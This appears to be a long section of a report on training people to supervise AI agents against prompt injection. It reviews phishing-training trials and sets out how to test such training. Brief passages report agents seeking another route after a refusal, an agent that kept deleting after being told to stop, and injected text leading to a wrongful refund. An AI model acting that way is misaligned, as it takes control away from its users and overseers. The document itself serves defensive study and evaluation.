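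People can't check everything an assistant does, so the third part concentrates on the actions that could harm them most. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists financial transfers, deletion, the handling of passwords and other credentials, permission changes and messages to outsiders. For each, the buyer asks whether she requested it, who will receive the money or information, and whether she can undo it. Wherever possible, she answers from an original source instead of the assistant's summary. Before paying for a hotel, for example, she opens its booking page and compares the price and dates with her request.

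In the exercise, eight of the 12 requests are legitimate, including one that looks odd but has a good explanation. Three go beyond the task or would pay the wrong person. The last doesn't contain enough information to judge, and the right response is to refuse it and say what is missing. The trainer shows people their mistakes after the first six requests, as Dissanayake and colleagues did halfway through their study, and then gives them the other six. Scoring should penalize people for refusing legitimate requests as well as for approving bad ones, or they could get full marks by refusing everything.

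In the final part of the training, people have to use the real controls. Refusing one request may not be enough, since *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another route after a refusal. Typing "stop" may not work either. The researcher in Yan's example told her agent to stop and it carried on deleting. Users should practise halting the task and disconnecting the account until they can do both without instructions.

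They should then report what happened and keep the conversation, because the security team may need it to find the hostile text. A useful report includes the time, what the user asked for and what the assistant did. Users should report a suspicious action even if they aren't sure it was an attack. Tang and colleagues' participants often protected themselves by stopping before they understood the problem, and security staff are better able to find the cause.

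### Whether training shifts the blame

A training course can make it easier for an employer to blame its staff. After the refund fraud at the lighting shop, a manager could produce the support worker's certificate and ask why he had clicked "approve". Tang and colleagues warn that unless somebody settles responsibility in advance, it falls by default on end-users, who are the least able to manage the risk. Dissanayake and colleagues argue that giving a person the final approval isn't enough to make that person's responsibility meaningful.

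Users choose what to delegate to an AI assistant, and often nobody else can make that choice for them. In tests by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, an assistant's reply to an email was right if the user had allowed it to act, but the same reply to the same email was wrong if the user had allowed it only to read.

This reply justifies teaching people to delegate well, but not holding them responsible for finding hidden attacks, which most people in HAT-Lab failed to do even when an alert interrupted them. An employee who connects the payroll folder to an assistant that plans office lunches has made a poor decision with the facts in front of her, but the support worker who approved the refund couldn't see anything he needed to know on his screen.

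Before the course starts, employers should put in writing what they will hold staff responsible for. They can expect staff to follow clear rules about accounts and passwords and to report problems promptly, but they should not discipline someone for approving a request that a careful colleague would also have approved. Staff who expect punishment may keep quiet, and the security team would then lose some of its earliest warnings.

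### What to leave to product designers

Designers should take over the parts of supervision that people do badly, especially enforcing the limits users set and looking for hidden text.

When a product asks for approval, it should describe the effect of the action in terms the user can check. "Delete 214 photographs permanently" is a better request than a line of code. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing whether the user can reverse an action. Tang and colleagues want confirmations to show what the agent inspected and which alternatives it considered. Designers would have to keep this short, because participants in Tang and colleagues' study already struggled to follow a written plan and a moving screen together.

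Products can also ask for approval less often. Yan suggests that a system could detect when somebody repeatedly approves messages to the same colleague and offer a rule for that colleague, while still asking about new recipients. For reversible actions, a short countdown could give the user time to cancel. The settings page could show how many requests an "ask" rule is likely to produce, so people don't choose it merely because it looks like the cautious middle option.

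Users also need a reliable way to stop the assistant. One visible control should end the task, cancel any pending actions and cut off the assistant's access to accounts, whatever the model outputs next.

Designers should test these features by planting errors and counting how many of them users catch, because users can feel more confident or more in control without being any safer.

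## What trials of phishing training show about behaviour

Researchers have rarely tested AI security training on people at work, but they have tested phishing training on tens of thousands of employees. In these trials, an employer sends staff simulated phishing emails and records who clicks. This measures what people do during normal work, whereas Aydin's trial of a three-minute AI lesson measured what people said they would do. Phishing also resembles prompt injection, since in both an attacker uses plausible text to exploit someone else's access. Phishing training is therefore the best comparison available, although it fits some roles much better than others.

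Most of these trials test embedded training, in which an employee who falls for a simulated phishing email immediately sees a page explaining the mistake. Employees who ignore the email don't see the page.

### The UC San Diego Health trial

Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed eight months of simulated phishing at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. The trial took place in 2023 and involved more than 19,500 employees. The medical centre randomly assigned them to five groups of about 3,950 people, who stayed in the same group throughout. Members of the control group who clicked saw an ordinary "404" error page that didn't mention phishing. The other groups saw one of four kinds of training:

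- **Generic static:** a page of tips
- **Generic interactive:** questions about an example phishing email
- **Contextual static:** tips applied to the email the person had just clicked on
- **Contextual interactive:** questions about that email

Each employee received one email a month from a set of ten, in an order that varied within each group. On average, about 12% of people in the trained groups clicked, compared with nearly 14% in the control group. The difference of 1.7 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small.

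| Subject of the email | Control group who clicked | Trained groups who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9% to 32.0% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 26.9% to 27.4% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4% to 20.1% |
| Benefits enrolment | 9.0% | 6.7% to 7.0% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0% to 1.3% |
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5% to 2.4% |

The choice of email affected the results far more than the training did. Across all five groups, the least effective lures fooled just under 2% of recipients and the most effective fooled about 31%. Avoiding one email also did not reliably predict avoiding later ones. In the first month 9.7% of employees clicked, but by the eighth 56% had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had avoided the first seven emails.

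The 1.7-point gain is the effect of running the programme, not of reading a training page. Recipients saw the training only if they clicked, and only about 10% did in a typical simulation, so most people in the trained groups had seen no training in the early months. An employer deciding whether to buy such a programme needs to know its overall effect, but that figure may understate how much a good lesson helps someone who pays attention to it.

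Few employees paid attention to the training. More than half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Depending on the kind of training, between 37% and 51% of sessions had no recorded reading time, though some browsers may have blocked the timer.

Employees who completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than those who were offered one but didn't finish it. This may be a selection effect, because people who finish optional training may be more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues point out that people who completed static training did no better than those who didn't, although they should have if careful people were more likely to finish. But employees only had to click a button to finish a static page, whereas they had to answer every question to finish an interactive session, so the interactive version could have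 selected a more diligent group.

Comparing the medical centre's original randomly assigned groups would avoid this problem, but it can't settle the question. The interactive and static groups both had average failure rates of about 12% across the ten emails. However, so few people finished the interactive sessions that even a real 19% benefit would hardly have changed the interactive group's average.

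The medical centre also required an annual security course with a strong emphasis on phishing. Employees who had taken it within the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year earlier. Everyone had taken the course at some point, so this doesn't prove that it was useless. However, earlier studies found that what people learn from such courses fades within months. If this course had worked in the same way, recent trainees should have clicked less often.

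The trial took place at one organisation and counted clicks, not stolen passwords. It also didn't measure whether training made people report suspicious emails faster.

### Earlier trials: reminders may matter more than lessons

The San Diego result was more favourable to training than the result of the largest earlier trial. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees of a large company over 15 months. Half of the employees saw a voluntary training page if they fell for an email by, for example, entering a password. These employees clicked on roughly 6% of the emails (3,593 clicks), compared with 5% (3,087 clicks) for the half who received no training. The researchers suggested that the page might have given employees a false sense that the company's IT department was protecting them.

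*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) reports a six-week trial in 2021 that tested which part of the training might help. The researchers sent three simulated phishing emails to 4,554 employees of a company in Switzerland. Some people who failed saw a training page. Others got an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that another failure would mean compulsory training. The control group got no feedback.

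Among people who failed at least once, 7.9% of the control group failed all three tests, compared with 0.7% of those who received only the training page and 1.5% of those who received only the warning email. The warning contained no advice on recognising phishing, yet it prevented repeat failures about as well as the training and reduced clicks more than the training did. Lain and colleagues concluded that training works mainly by reminding people that phishing exists. This is plausible, but the 7.9% was only about ten people, and the warning also involved recipients' managers.

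Other changes made little difference. Sending the training a day later worked about as well as showing it immediately, and promising chocolates for reporting phishing didn't reduce failures. Compulsory training didn't significantly help those who had failed twice. In interviews, some employees said they had mistaken the simulation for a real attack that the company had blocked, which supports the earlier suggestion of a false sense of security.

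*Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention*, by Yeng, Fauzi and colleagues, tested a reminder given before a simulated phishing email at a hospital in Norway. Some staff completed a questionnaire containing a message about the conflict between people's security beliefs and their actions, while others completed a version without it. Later, 44% of those who had seen the message clicked on the phishing email, compared with 65% of those who hadn't. The hospital had invited about 830 people, but these groups contained only 32 and 34. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from a fall of 44 percentage points to a rise of 3, so the trial can't show whether the message worked.

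### A compulsory course at a financial firm

The results may be weak because employees close voluntary training pages without reading them. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) tested mandatory training on 12,511 employees of a US financial technology firm. Each employee received one simulated phishing email. Before the email arrived, one group watched video lectures and passed a quiz, and another also practised on sample emails. The control group took the course after the trial.

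The training had no significant effect on click rates, which were 9.8% in the control group, 10.6% among people who had only the lectures and 10.4% among those who also did the exercises. The difficulty of the email did affect click rates, which were 7.0% for easy emails, 8.7% for medium ones and 15.0% for hard ones. The researchers rated difficulty on the NIST Phish Scale, which considers how many warning signs an email contains and how well it fits the recipient's work.

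The data don't fully support the paper's title. The firm had to train most of its staff on schedule, so the control group had only 462 people. A rough calculation from the published rates gives a 95% interval for the effect of training, from a click rate about 2 percentage points lower to one 3.5 points higher. The trial therefore can't rule out a benefit as large as the one in San Diego.

Training may also have helped with the hardest emails. The difference between trained and untrained staff was 9 to 10 points more favourable to training on hard emails than on easy ones. Rozema and Davis call the overall interaction between training and difficulty statistically insignificant, but its p-value is 0.014, below the usual 0.05 threshold. If the firm distributed the emails evenly, only about 170 people in the control group received a hard one, so another trial should check this result before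 anyone relies on it.

### Why one study reported a 52% fall

Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, reported a much larger improvement. They sent more than 13,000 simulated emails over 12 months to about 1,300 employees at 20 companies with the same owner. Anyone who failed had to complete a short course before returning to work. The failure rate was 8.5% in January and averaged 4.2% in the last three months of the year. The researchers reported a 52% reduction within six to eight months.

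| Trial | Employees | Training | Control group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lain and colleagues, 15 months | 14,733 | Voluntary page after a failure | Half of employees | More clicks with training |
| Lain and colleagues, six weeks | 4,554 | Page or warning after a failure | 510 people | Fewer repeat failures with either |
| Ho and colleagues | 19,789 | Four kinds of page after a click | About a fifth of employees | 1.7 points fewer clicks |
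| Rozema and Davis | 12,511 | Compulsory course beforehand | 462 people | No significant difference |
| Tóth and colleagues | About 1,300 | Compulsory course after a failure | None | Failures down from 8.5% to 4.2% |

Tóth and colleagues emphasise that their training was compulsory, but so was the course at the financial firm. A more likely reason for the disagreement is that their study had no control group, so it can't show how much of the fall in failures was due to the training.

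The difficulty of the emails could explain much of the fall. The paper lists 31 templates, with failure rates from 0% to 36%, but not when the companies used each one. Emails about Black Friday deals and holiday gifts, which presumably went out late in the year, had failure rates of only 1.6% and 2.3%. In the San Diego control group, failures would have dropped from 31% to 3% without any training if the medical centre had sent everyone the vacation email first and the login email last.

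Staff turnover and holidays also affect the figures. During hiring periods, new employees made up less than 10% of the workforce but caused about a quarter of the failures. At 10% of the workforce, they would have failed about three times as often as everyone else. A month without new staff would then have a failure rate about a sixth lower, even if nobody's behaviour changed. The lowest rate of the year, 2.8%, came in August, when many people were away.

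Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of people who failed once didn't fail again, and credit the immediate feedback. Chance alone could produce a similar figure. Employees received about ten emails each and failed 5.1% of the time. If every employee had a 5.1% chance of failing each email and never learned anything, about 78% of those who failed would still fail only once.

The training may have helped, and the study followed people for longer than most studies do. But an employer can't use the 52% figure to predict what a similar programme would achieve. The trials with control groups suggest a small benefit at best.

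### Why people who click can't simply be compared with the rest

Most employers have no control group, only a record of who clicked on each email. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily such records mislead. It uses data from 17 simulated campaigns that a US university ran between 2016 and 2020. The data cover 19,341 employees and contain 192,840 observations, each recording what one employee did with one email.

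Everyone who clicked, and no one else, saw a teaching page. Of those people, 20.0% clicked on the next email they received, compared with 9.3% of people who hadn't clicked. Many of the people who saw the page were already more likely to click than their colleagues, so this difference doesn't show that the page doubles the risk. The other 80% avoided the next email, but many of them would have avoided it anyway, so this doesn't show that the page works well.

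Hydari and colleagues used two statistical adjustments to separate the effect of clicking from differences between employees who click and those who don't. One weighted observations so that the two groups had similar recorded histories. The other accounted for lasting differences between employees, using information such as whether they clicked on the first email they received.

| Adjustment | Estimated increase in the chance of clicking next time |
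|---|---|
| Neither | 11.6 points |
| Recorded history only | 9.8 points |
| Both | 7.1 points |
| Lasting differences only, using a different type of model | 1.4 points |

The researchers treat 1.4 and 7.1 points as plausible lower and upper limits on persistence, which is how much one click, followed by the teaching page, raises the chance of another. These limits depend on assumptions about what the adjustments leave out. The paper's claim that most repeat clicking reflects lasting differences between people is true only near the lower limit. At the upper limit, the adjustments remove only about 39% of the original 11.6 points.

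Because everyone who clicked saw the page, the study can't separate the page's effect from the click's. Persistence might have been worse without any teaching. Hydari and colleagues suggest that a friendly page with no penalty can embolden people by making a click seem harmless. In support, they note that persistence was 8.0 points among people who spent at least 20 seconds on the page and 6.9 among those who left within 10 seconds. But people chose how long to stay, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

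Clicking on one phishing email raised the chance of clicking on the next by much less with some teaching pages than with others. When the page had none of the four features the researchers studied, the increase was 6.2 percentage points. It was 1.3 points when the page discussed the emotions or mental shortcuts that the email had exploited, and adding a clear request to report suspicious emails reduced it to almost zero. Pointing out warning signs on the fake website also seemed to help, but marking them on a copy of the email was associated with a slightly larger increase.

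These results suggest ideas worth testing in a trial, but they don't establish design rules. The university didn't randomly assign the pages, and each campaign had its own email and page. Pages that discussed emotion appeared only after emails that appealed to curiosity, and those emails were followed by less persistence in general. The emails may therefore explain some of the effect attributed to the pages.

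Persistence also depended on whether the next email used the same persuasive tactics as the last, such as urgency or an appeal to authority. It was about 4 points when the emails shared no tactics and 11 points when they shared all of them. An employer that always sends similar emails may therefore get a different impression of its staff than one that varies them.

### The debate about what training is for

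In *Beyond the Click* (*IEEE Security & Privacy*, June 2026), NIST researchers Dawkins and Haney bring together three experts from universities and industry to debate phishing training. The experts discuss why many programmes fail to change behaviour, how to measure success meaningfully, and how organisations can become more resilient. The title reflects a common criticism that clicks are only part of what matters.

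A single early report lets the security team block a phishing email before most colleagues have opened it. In the 15-month trial by Lain and colleagues, employees reported simulated emails 11,035 times, fast enough to reveal a new campaign within minutes. At the financial firm, 17 templates received both reports and clicks, and for about half of them somebody reported the email before anybody clicked. Rozema and Davis found no significant evidence that training improved this. But these results show that an organisation can benefit from alert employees even if many of their colleagues still click.

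Ho and colleagues doubt that training in its current form is worth the cost and think technical protection would probably be a better investment. They recommend physical security keys, and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website, because both can protect someone who has been fooled. The evidence supports putting technical protection first, but it doesn't show that every kind of training is useless. For example, none of these trials tested individual lessons from a live instructor.

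### What carries over to AI products

None of these trials involved an AI assistant, so everything below is inference. The safest inferences are about measurement, because they depend more on arithmetic than on psychology. If an employer shows a lesson to people who approve a harmful request from an agent, those people will differ from their colleagues, just as the people who clicked at the university did. If the next simulated attack is easier to notice, failures will fall even if no one has learned anything.

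**End-users** of AI agents are harder to compare with people who receive phishing emails. A phishing recipient can see the hostile text, but an agent's user has delegated the task and may never see it, like the support worker at the lighting shop. Teaching people to recognise attacks will therefore probably help less with agents than with phishing, where the gain was already small. The poor results in HAT-Lab are consistent with this.

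Approval requests from AI agents are the closest match to phishing emails, because the user makes a quick decision in the middle of other work. But ignoring a strange email usually has no consequences, while refusing an agent's request can hold up a job the user wants done. People may therefore approve bad requests more readily than they click on bad links.

If phishing is mainly a problem of attention, as Lain and colleagues concluded, a warning beside a risky request should help more than a lesson weeks earlier. In the 15-month trial, warnings on simulated emails cut clicks by about two-thirds, and a short warning worked as well as a detailed one. However, the organisers already knew where the attacks were, as with the alerts in HAT-Lab. A real assistant would also raise false alarms, and users might learn to ignore its warnings.

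Phishing trials are much weaker evidence about training users to choose what an AI assistant can access than about training them to recognise attacks. Users can make that choice once, without hurrying, so it is more like installing a password manager than spotting a phishing email. Disappointing phishing results are a good reason to spend less time teaching users to recognise attacks, but not to stop teaching them to disconnect accounts from an assistant.

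Developers make fewer and more deliberate decisions than employees sorting through email. A developer who gives an assistant permission to issue refunds may have days to think about it, and a colleague can review the change before release. Lack of knowledge is also a bigger part of the problem for developers. Most employees already know that phishing exists, but even many security professionals misunderstand prompt injection. Training should therefore have more room to improve developers' decisions than employees' responses to phishing.

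That is a reason to try it but doesn't show that it works, and the developers in Bappy and colleagues' study often failed to act on what they knew. For people like them, a required question in the design review may be more useful than another lesson, because it reminds them when they are making the decision. Developers also approve commands from coding agents all day, and while doing so they probably behave more like busy office workers than careful designers.

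The same distinction applies within data and security teams. A data engineer deciding whether to accept a dataset can stop to investigate where it came from, while an analyst clearing a long queue of AI-summarised alerts makes many quick, mostly routine judgements. The results of phishing trials probably apply better to the analyst's work than to the engineer's, even if both have taken the same course.

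## How to measure whether AI security training works

Phishing trials can suggest how people will behave with AI products, but an employer has to test its own course to know whether it works. Most firms don't have enough staff to detect a small effect, but they can still find out which mistakes people make and whether a course has produced a large improvement.

### Which outcomes to trust

The table ranks six common outcomes from weakest to strongest.

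| Outcome | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | Who reached the end of the course | Whether they learned anything |
| Quiz score | What people know when someone asks | Whether they think of it while working |
| Stated intention | What people expect or hope to do | What they do when busy |
| Action in a simulation | Whether people can make the right decision | Whether they make it when they aren't expecting a test |
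| Action at work | What people do during their normal jobs | How much harm this prevents |
| Incidents | How much harm occurred | Whether training made the difference |

A big rise in quiz scores after security training is a poor guide to what people will do. *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) combined the results of 69 studies of general security training. Training improved knowledge, attitudes and similar outcomes by 1.02 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's scores vary), but behaviour by only 0.36. The 95% interval for behaviour ran from −0.09 to 0.80, so the true average effect could be nothing or quite large. Its conclusion that current training shows a "clear inability" to change behaviour is stronger than that interval supports.

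Satisfaction surveys are even weaker evidence. At a workshop for *SentinelSphere*, a security platform with a teaching component, 86.1% of participants were satisfied and 91.7% understood its traffic-light warnings. The researchers acknowledge that these figures don't establish lasting change in behaviour.

People's stated intentions can also be a misleading guide to what they will do. Before Yan's simulated day with an AI assistant, participants said how they would want an assistant to handle various actions. The group who wrote their own rules later approved 24 of the 56 requests they received for overreach actions that they had said an assistant should never take.

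Records of real work are better, but the employer has to know which decisions were right. If a log shows that someone approved 300 requests, the employer still can't tell how many they should have refused. The employer can solve this by adding a few harmless test requests whose correct answers it already knows, which is called seeding.

Incidents matter most, but they are usually too rare to show whether a course worked. Suppose a firm has four incidents in the year before training and two in the year after. If the risk hadn't changed, six incidents would still split at least this unevenly about 69% of the time. Training can also increase the number of recorded incidents, because staff report attacks they would previously have missed. For most employers, the best main measure is therefore how people respond to test attacks planted in their normal work.

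### Measures for each role

Each measure of how cautious people are needs a matching check that they can still do their jobs. Otherwise a developer could score well by blocking every feature.

| Role | Behaviour to measure | Matching check |
|---|---|---|
| Application developers | Seeded design flaws found in review; paths from untrusted input to harmful actions closed before release; unnecessary permissions removed | Sound designs approved; ordinary customer requests still work |
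| Data and model teams | Unverified datasets rejected or sent for checking; poisoned records removed; time taken to trace everything from one source | Sound datasets accepted; good records kept |
| Security staff | Time to detect a seeded attack; time to contain it; share of affected sessions found | Harmless sessions wrongly flagged; normal services kept running |
| End-users | Overreach actions refused; overreach actions reported; unneeded accounts disconnected | Legitimate actions approved |

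Evaluators should count refusals and reports separately. Hydari and colleagues, in their study of phishing records, define "safe handling" as reporting an email without clicking on it, because some people click first and report afterwards. They estimate that a click raised the chance of reporting the next email by 0.8 percentage points, but also made another click more likely. A firm that looked only at reports would have seen an improvement. Similarly, a user who approves a bad payment by an AI assistant and then reports it helps the security team, but the firm may not recover the money.

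Measures of how long people take to find an attack can mislead when some never find it. If five analysts find it in 20 minutes and five miss it, an average of 20 minutes leaves out the five who missed it. A better measure is the share who found it within a fixed time, such as one hour.

Security teams can measure training by how many malicious emails analysts correctly identify per minute. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) used this measure in a Microsoft trial of the company's own AI tool for sorting reported emails. Analysts with the tool correctly identified up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. The trial tested a product rather than training, but the measure covers both speed and accuracy. Bono also found that analysts didn't simply accept the tool's verdict when it called an email malicious. A training trial should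 separately count how often analysts accept an AI tool's verdict when it wrongly calls something harmless, since that mistake lets an attacker through.

Scoring developers' code as simply secure or insecure can hide their progress. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 44 professional developers two tasks involving secure connections and logins. None of the solutions they checked was fully secure, so such a score would have given everyone zero. Counting individual flaws showed some differences. Asking the developers whether their code was secure would not have helped much, because after 88 tasks only 11 answers acknowledged that it was insecure.

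### How to run the trial

The procedure below uses an end-user course as its example, but the other roles need the same steps.

1. **Choose the main outcome and the date of the analysis in advance.** An early poster from Rozema and Davis's trial, *Does Phishing Training Work?*, reported that interactive training had increased reporting by 37% among about 4,000 employees. The full trial found no significant effect on reporting. An employer that checks the results every week and stops when they look good is likely to mistake chance for success.

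2. **Measure everyone before the course.** This baseline shows how often people already make the right decision. Don't give anyone feedback on it yet, because the feedback would be a form of training.

3. **Assign whole teams at random.** Colleagues share advice, so training half a team may also change the other half. Rozema and Davis randomly assigned individuals but balanced the groups across departments, and a trial that assigns teams can do the same. This prevents all the finance teams from ending up in one group.

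4. **Train the control group later.** Everyone eventually gets the course, which makes the delay easier to justify. Until then, the control group can have a lesson of the same length on another security subject. The comparison will then show whether the content works, since any security lesson may remind people to be careful.

5. **Make the tests equally difficult.** Have two people rate each test separately, try it on staff outside the trial, and give half of each group version A first and the other half version B. In Mousavi and colleagues' study, everyone produced working code for one task, but without AI assistance only 10 of 22 did so for the other. Developers who had all done the harder task first would have seemed to improve without learning anything.

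6. **Include attacks that the course didn't cover.** If the lesson used hidden text in an email, test people with a false entry in a supplier database or an altered tool description. The results will show whether people have learned more than the examples.

7. **Test again after some months.** Gains on security quizzes can disappear within four or five months, or even one, according to studies that Ho and colleagues cite. A follow-up at about six months is therefore much more informative than another test the next week. The control group should wait until then for its training, with technical limits protecting both groups in the meantime.

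8. **Count everyone in the group they were assigned to.** Rozema and Davis analysed only the 89% of employees who completed their part in the trial. The completion rates were similar across groups, which is reassuring, but people who avoid a course may also be careless with requests. Leaving them out would show how well the course works for cooperative employees, not for the whole firm.

Test materials can have unexpected faults. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) describes a test in which AI models acted as approvers for another agent. They refused 16% of legitimate requests that resembled attacks, but about 2% once the researchers set aside a problem caused by placeholder text. People might also refuse a request because it contains an obviously fake name, so a trial run should ask them why they refused. *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026) is a useful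 model for a shared test bank. It contains phishing and legitimate workplace emails and reports, by subject, how accurately people classified them. A similar bank of agent requests would help employers choose tests of equal difficulty.

Organisers also need to check that each test reached the person. At UC San Diego Health, email filters quarantined nearly all the simulated messages for part of the control group in two months, and Microsoft's automatic link checker opened some links before employees did. Ho and colleagues had to remove these results. In tests of AI products, the model may ignore a planted injection, so the user never sees a bad request to refuse. A trial of users should therefore script the bad request so that everyone sees it. The security team should test separately whether the model follows injections.

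#### Consent and punishment

Employees should know that tests will happen during a given period, but not exactly when or in what form. NIST's guide by Merritt and colleagues recommends this for phishing exercises. It also advises employers not to punish or single out employees for their responses, and to involve the legal team in designing the exercises. UC San Diego Health assured employees that their results would not affect their employment.

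General notice is enough for many routine exercises, but an employer that wants to record screens, interview people or publish the results should ask for individual consent and seek an ethics review. It should also let people decline without their manager finding out. Managers should see results only for large groups, because in a team of eight, a report that "one person approved the payment" may reveal who it was.

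The tests must not cause the harm they simulate. A planted payment request should name a dummy account that can't receive money, and a poisoned document should go into a copy of the company's document store. Someone outside the trial needs to know about the test and be able to stop it, in case the security team treats it as a real emergency.

### How many people the trial needs

The number depends mainly on how large an effect the employer wants to detect. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists, and aim for an 80% chance (the trial's "power") of finding a real difference of the chosen size. For an outcome such as "refused the request", each group then needs *n* people:

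*n* = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the expected rates without and with training, and p̄ is their average. The numbers 1.96 and 0.842 come from the 5% and 80% targets.

Suppose 9% of untrained users notice a hidden attack and the employer hopes that training will double this to 18%. The average is 13.5%, so:

*n* = [1.96 × 0.4833 + 0.842 × 0.4791]² ÷ 0.09² = 1.824 ÷ 0.0081 ≈ 225.2

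The trial needs 226 people in each group, or 452 altogether.

Detecting smaller effects requires far more people. A trial needs about 4,500 people per group to detect a fall in unsafe approvals from 10% to 8.3%. That 1.7-percentage-point difference matches the benefit in the San Diego phishing trial. For that trial, Ho and colleagues had calculated that 2,095 people per group would give a 90% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. They could detect a smaller difference because they had more people than that, tested them repeatedly and combined the trained groups.

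These figures assume that each person's result is independent. People in the same team share managers, habits and software, so a trial that assigns whole teams needs more of them. The usual correction is:

1 + (team size − 1) × intra-team correlation

The intra-team correlation is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between teams. With teams of eight and a correlation of 0.05, the correction is 1 + 7 × 0.05 = 1.35. Detecting a rise from 9% to 18% now requires about 306 people, or 39 teams, per group. Detecting the smaller effect requires about 6,100 people per group. The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, and the employer should replace it with an estimate from the baseline or a similar trial. If it were 0.15, the correction would be 2.05.

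Repeated decisions by one person need the same correction. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compared four approval screens by giving 80 volunteers 12 decisions each. Each screen therefore had 240 decisions, but from only 20 people. If decisions by the same person had a correlation of 0.2, those 240 would carry about as much information as one decision from each of 75 people. Asking each person for more decisions is still an easy way to improve a small study, although each extra decision adds less.

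### Telling better judgement from more suspicion

People can stop more attacks just by refusing more requests, so a trial has to measure both how often they refuse and how well they tell harmful requests from legitimate ones, which is called discrimination. *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype* describes a test that does this for email. People spend about 10 minutes rating 40 safe and phishing emails on a four-point scale of suspicion, and researchers calculate a discrimination score called d′ ("d-prime").

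The d′ score compares the share of harmful requests people refuse with the share of legitimate requests they refuse. The calculation converts each share to a z-score (the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area below it) and subtracts the second z-score from the first. A d′ of 0 means people refuse harmful and legitimate requests equally often, and a higher score means people distinguish the two better.

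Suppose a course produces these results:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions refused | 60% | 75% |
| Legitimate actions refused | 10% | 25% |
| Calculation | 0.25 − (−1.28) | 0.674 − (−0.674) |
| d′ | 1.53 | 1.35 |

After the course, people refused more actions overall but were worse at telling harmful actions from legitimate ones. They stopped 75% of harmful actions and refused 25% of legitimate ones. If they had only become more suspicious and could still tell the two apart as well as before, refusing that many legitimate actions would have let them stop about 81% of harmful ones. An employer that looked only at harmful actions would miss this decline and call the course a success.

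People who learn a warning sign too literally can reject legitimate messages. In *Alexa, What’s a Phishing Email?*, a study of phishing lessons given by a voice assistant, participants in every group were too suspicious of legitimate emails. One person rejected a real message from a mayor's office because it used "authority", which attackers also use. A course that teaches people to distrust urgent payment requests could have the same effect on a finance team, where many genuine payments are urgent.

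A course that lowers d′ can still be worthwhile, depending on how common attacks are and how much each mistake costs. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are harmful. After the course, people stop 1.5 more harmful actions and refuse 148.5 more legitimate ones, or 99 wrongful refusals for each extra attack stopped. If a wrongful refusal costs £2.50 in staff time, the change saves money when an attack costs more than about £250. But the employer could get at least as much benefit without paying for a course, by telling people to refuse when in doubt. The calculation also leaves out the risk that constant false alarms make people stop checking.

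Reports should give both refusal rates alongside d′. In Yan's study, people who had to approve or refuse each action blocked 59.6% of overreach and completed 94.1% of the required actions, which gives a d′ of roughly 1.8. The score alone wouldn't show that two-fifths of the overreach still went ahead. With few decisions, d′ is unstable, and it becomes infinite if someone refuses every harmful request. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests before calculating each rate. The trial should then compare the average change in each group, with a margin of uncertainty.

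### What a firm with 40 developers can learn

A trial with 20 trained and 20 untrained developers and a yes-or-no outcome can reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise from 20% to about 63% in the share who find a flaw. A better test scores each developer, for example on how many of ten flaws planted in a set of designs they find. The trial could then reliably detect a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. If baseline scores have a correlation of 0.7 with later ones, adjusting for them reduces this to about 0.63. The average effect on behaviour in Prümmer and colleagues' analysis was 0.36, so even this improved trial could easily fail to detect the effect of a useful course.

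Mousavi and colleagues got more data from a small group by having each developer do one task with an AI coding assistant and another without it, in varied order. Two reviewers checked the code separately and agreed almost perfectly. This design works for tools because researchers can take the tool away. A firm can't train developers first and then use them as an untrained comparison, because they will still have what they learned.

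The firm can, however, delay the training for half of its 40 developers. All 40 first review a set of designs containing planted flaws. The firm then pairs people with similar scores, preferably from the same team, and tosses a coin to decide which member of each pair takes the course first. Once those 20 have finished the course, everyone reviews a new set of designs. The other 20 then take the course, and all 40 do a third review some months later.

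Randomly assigning whole teams would be a mistake here. Forty developers might make up only five teams, so one unusually careful team leader could determine the result. Assigning individuals has a smaller problem: trained developers can pass on some of what they learn to untrained colleagues, which will probably make the course look less effective than it is.

The firm can analyse the second review by counting the pairs in which the trained developer improved more. If that happened in 15 of the 20 pairs, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. For 14 pairs, the figure is about 12%. A result of 12 or 13 pairs would be inconclusive and wouldn't show that the course failed.

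The firm can learn other things without detecting an average effect. If none of the 40 developers finds a path through stored documents, the true rate for similar developers is probably no more than about 9%, based on the Wilson interval. That is enough evidence for the firm to add the path to its design checklist immediately. The firm can also ask a few developers to explain their reasoning as they work, to find out whether they miss the flaw or see it and leave it to another team.

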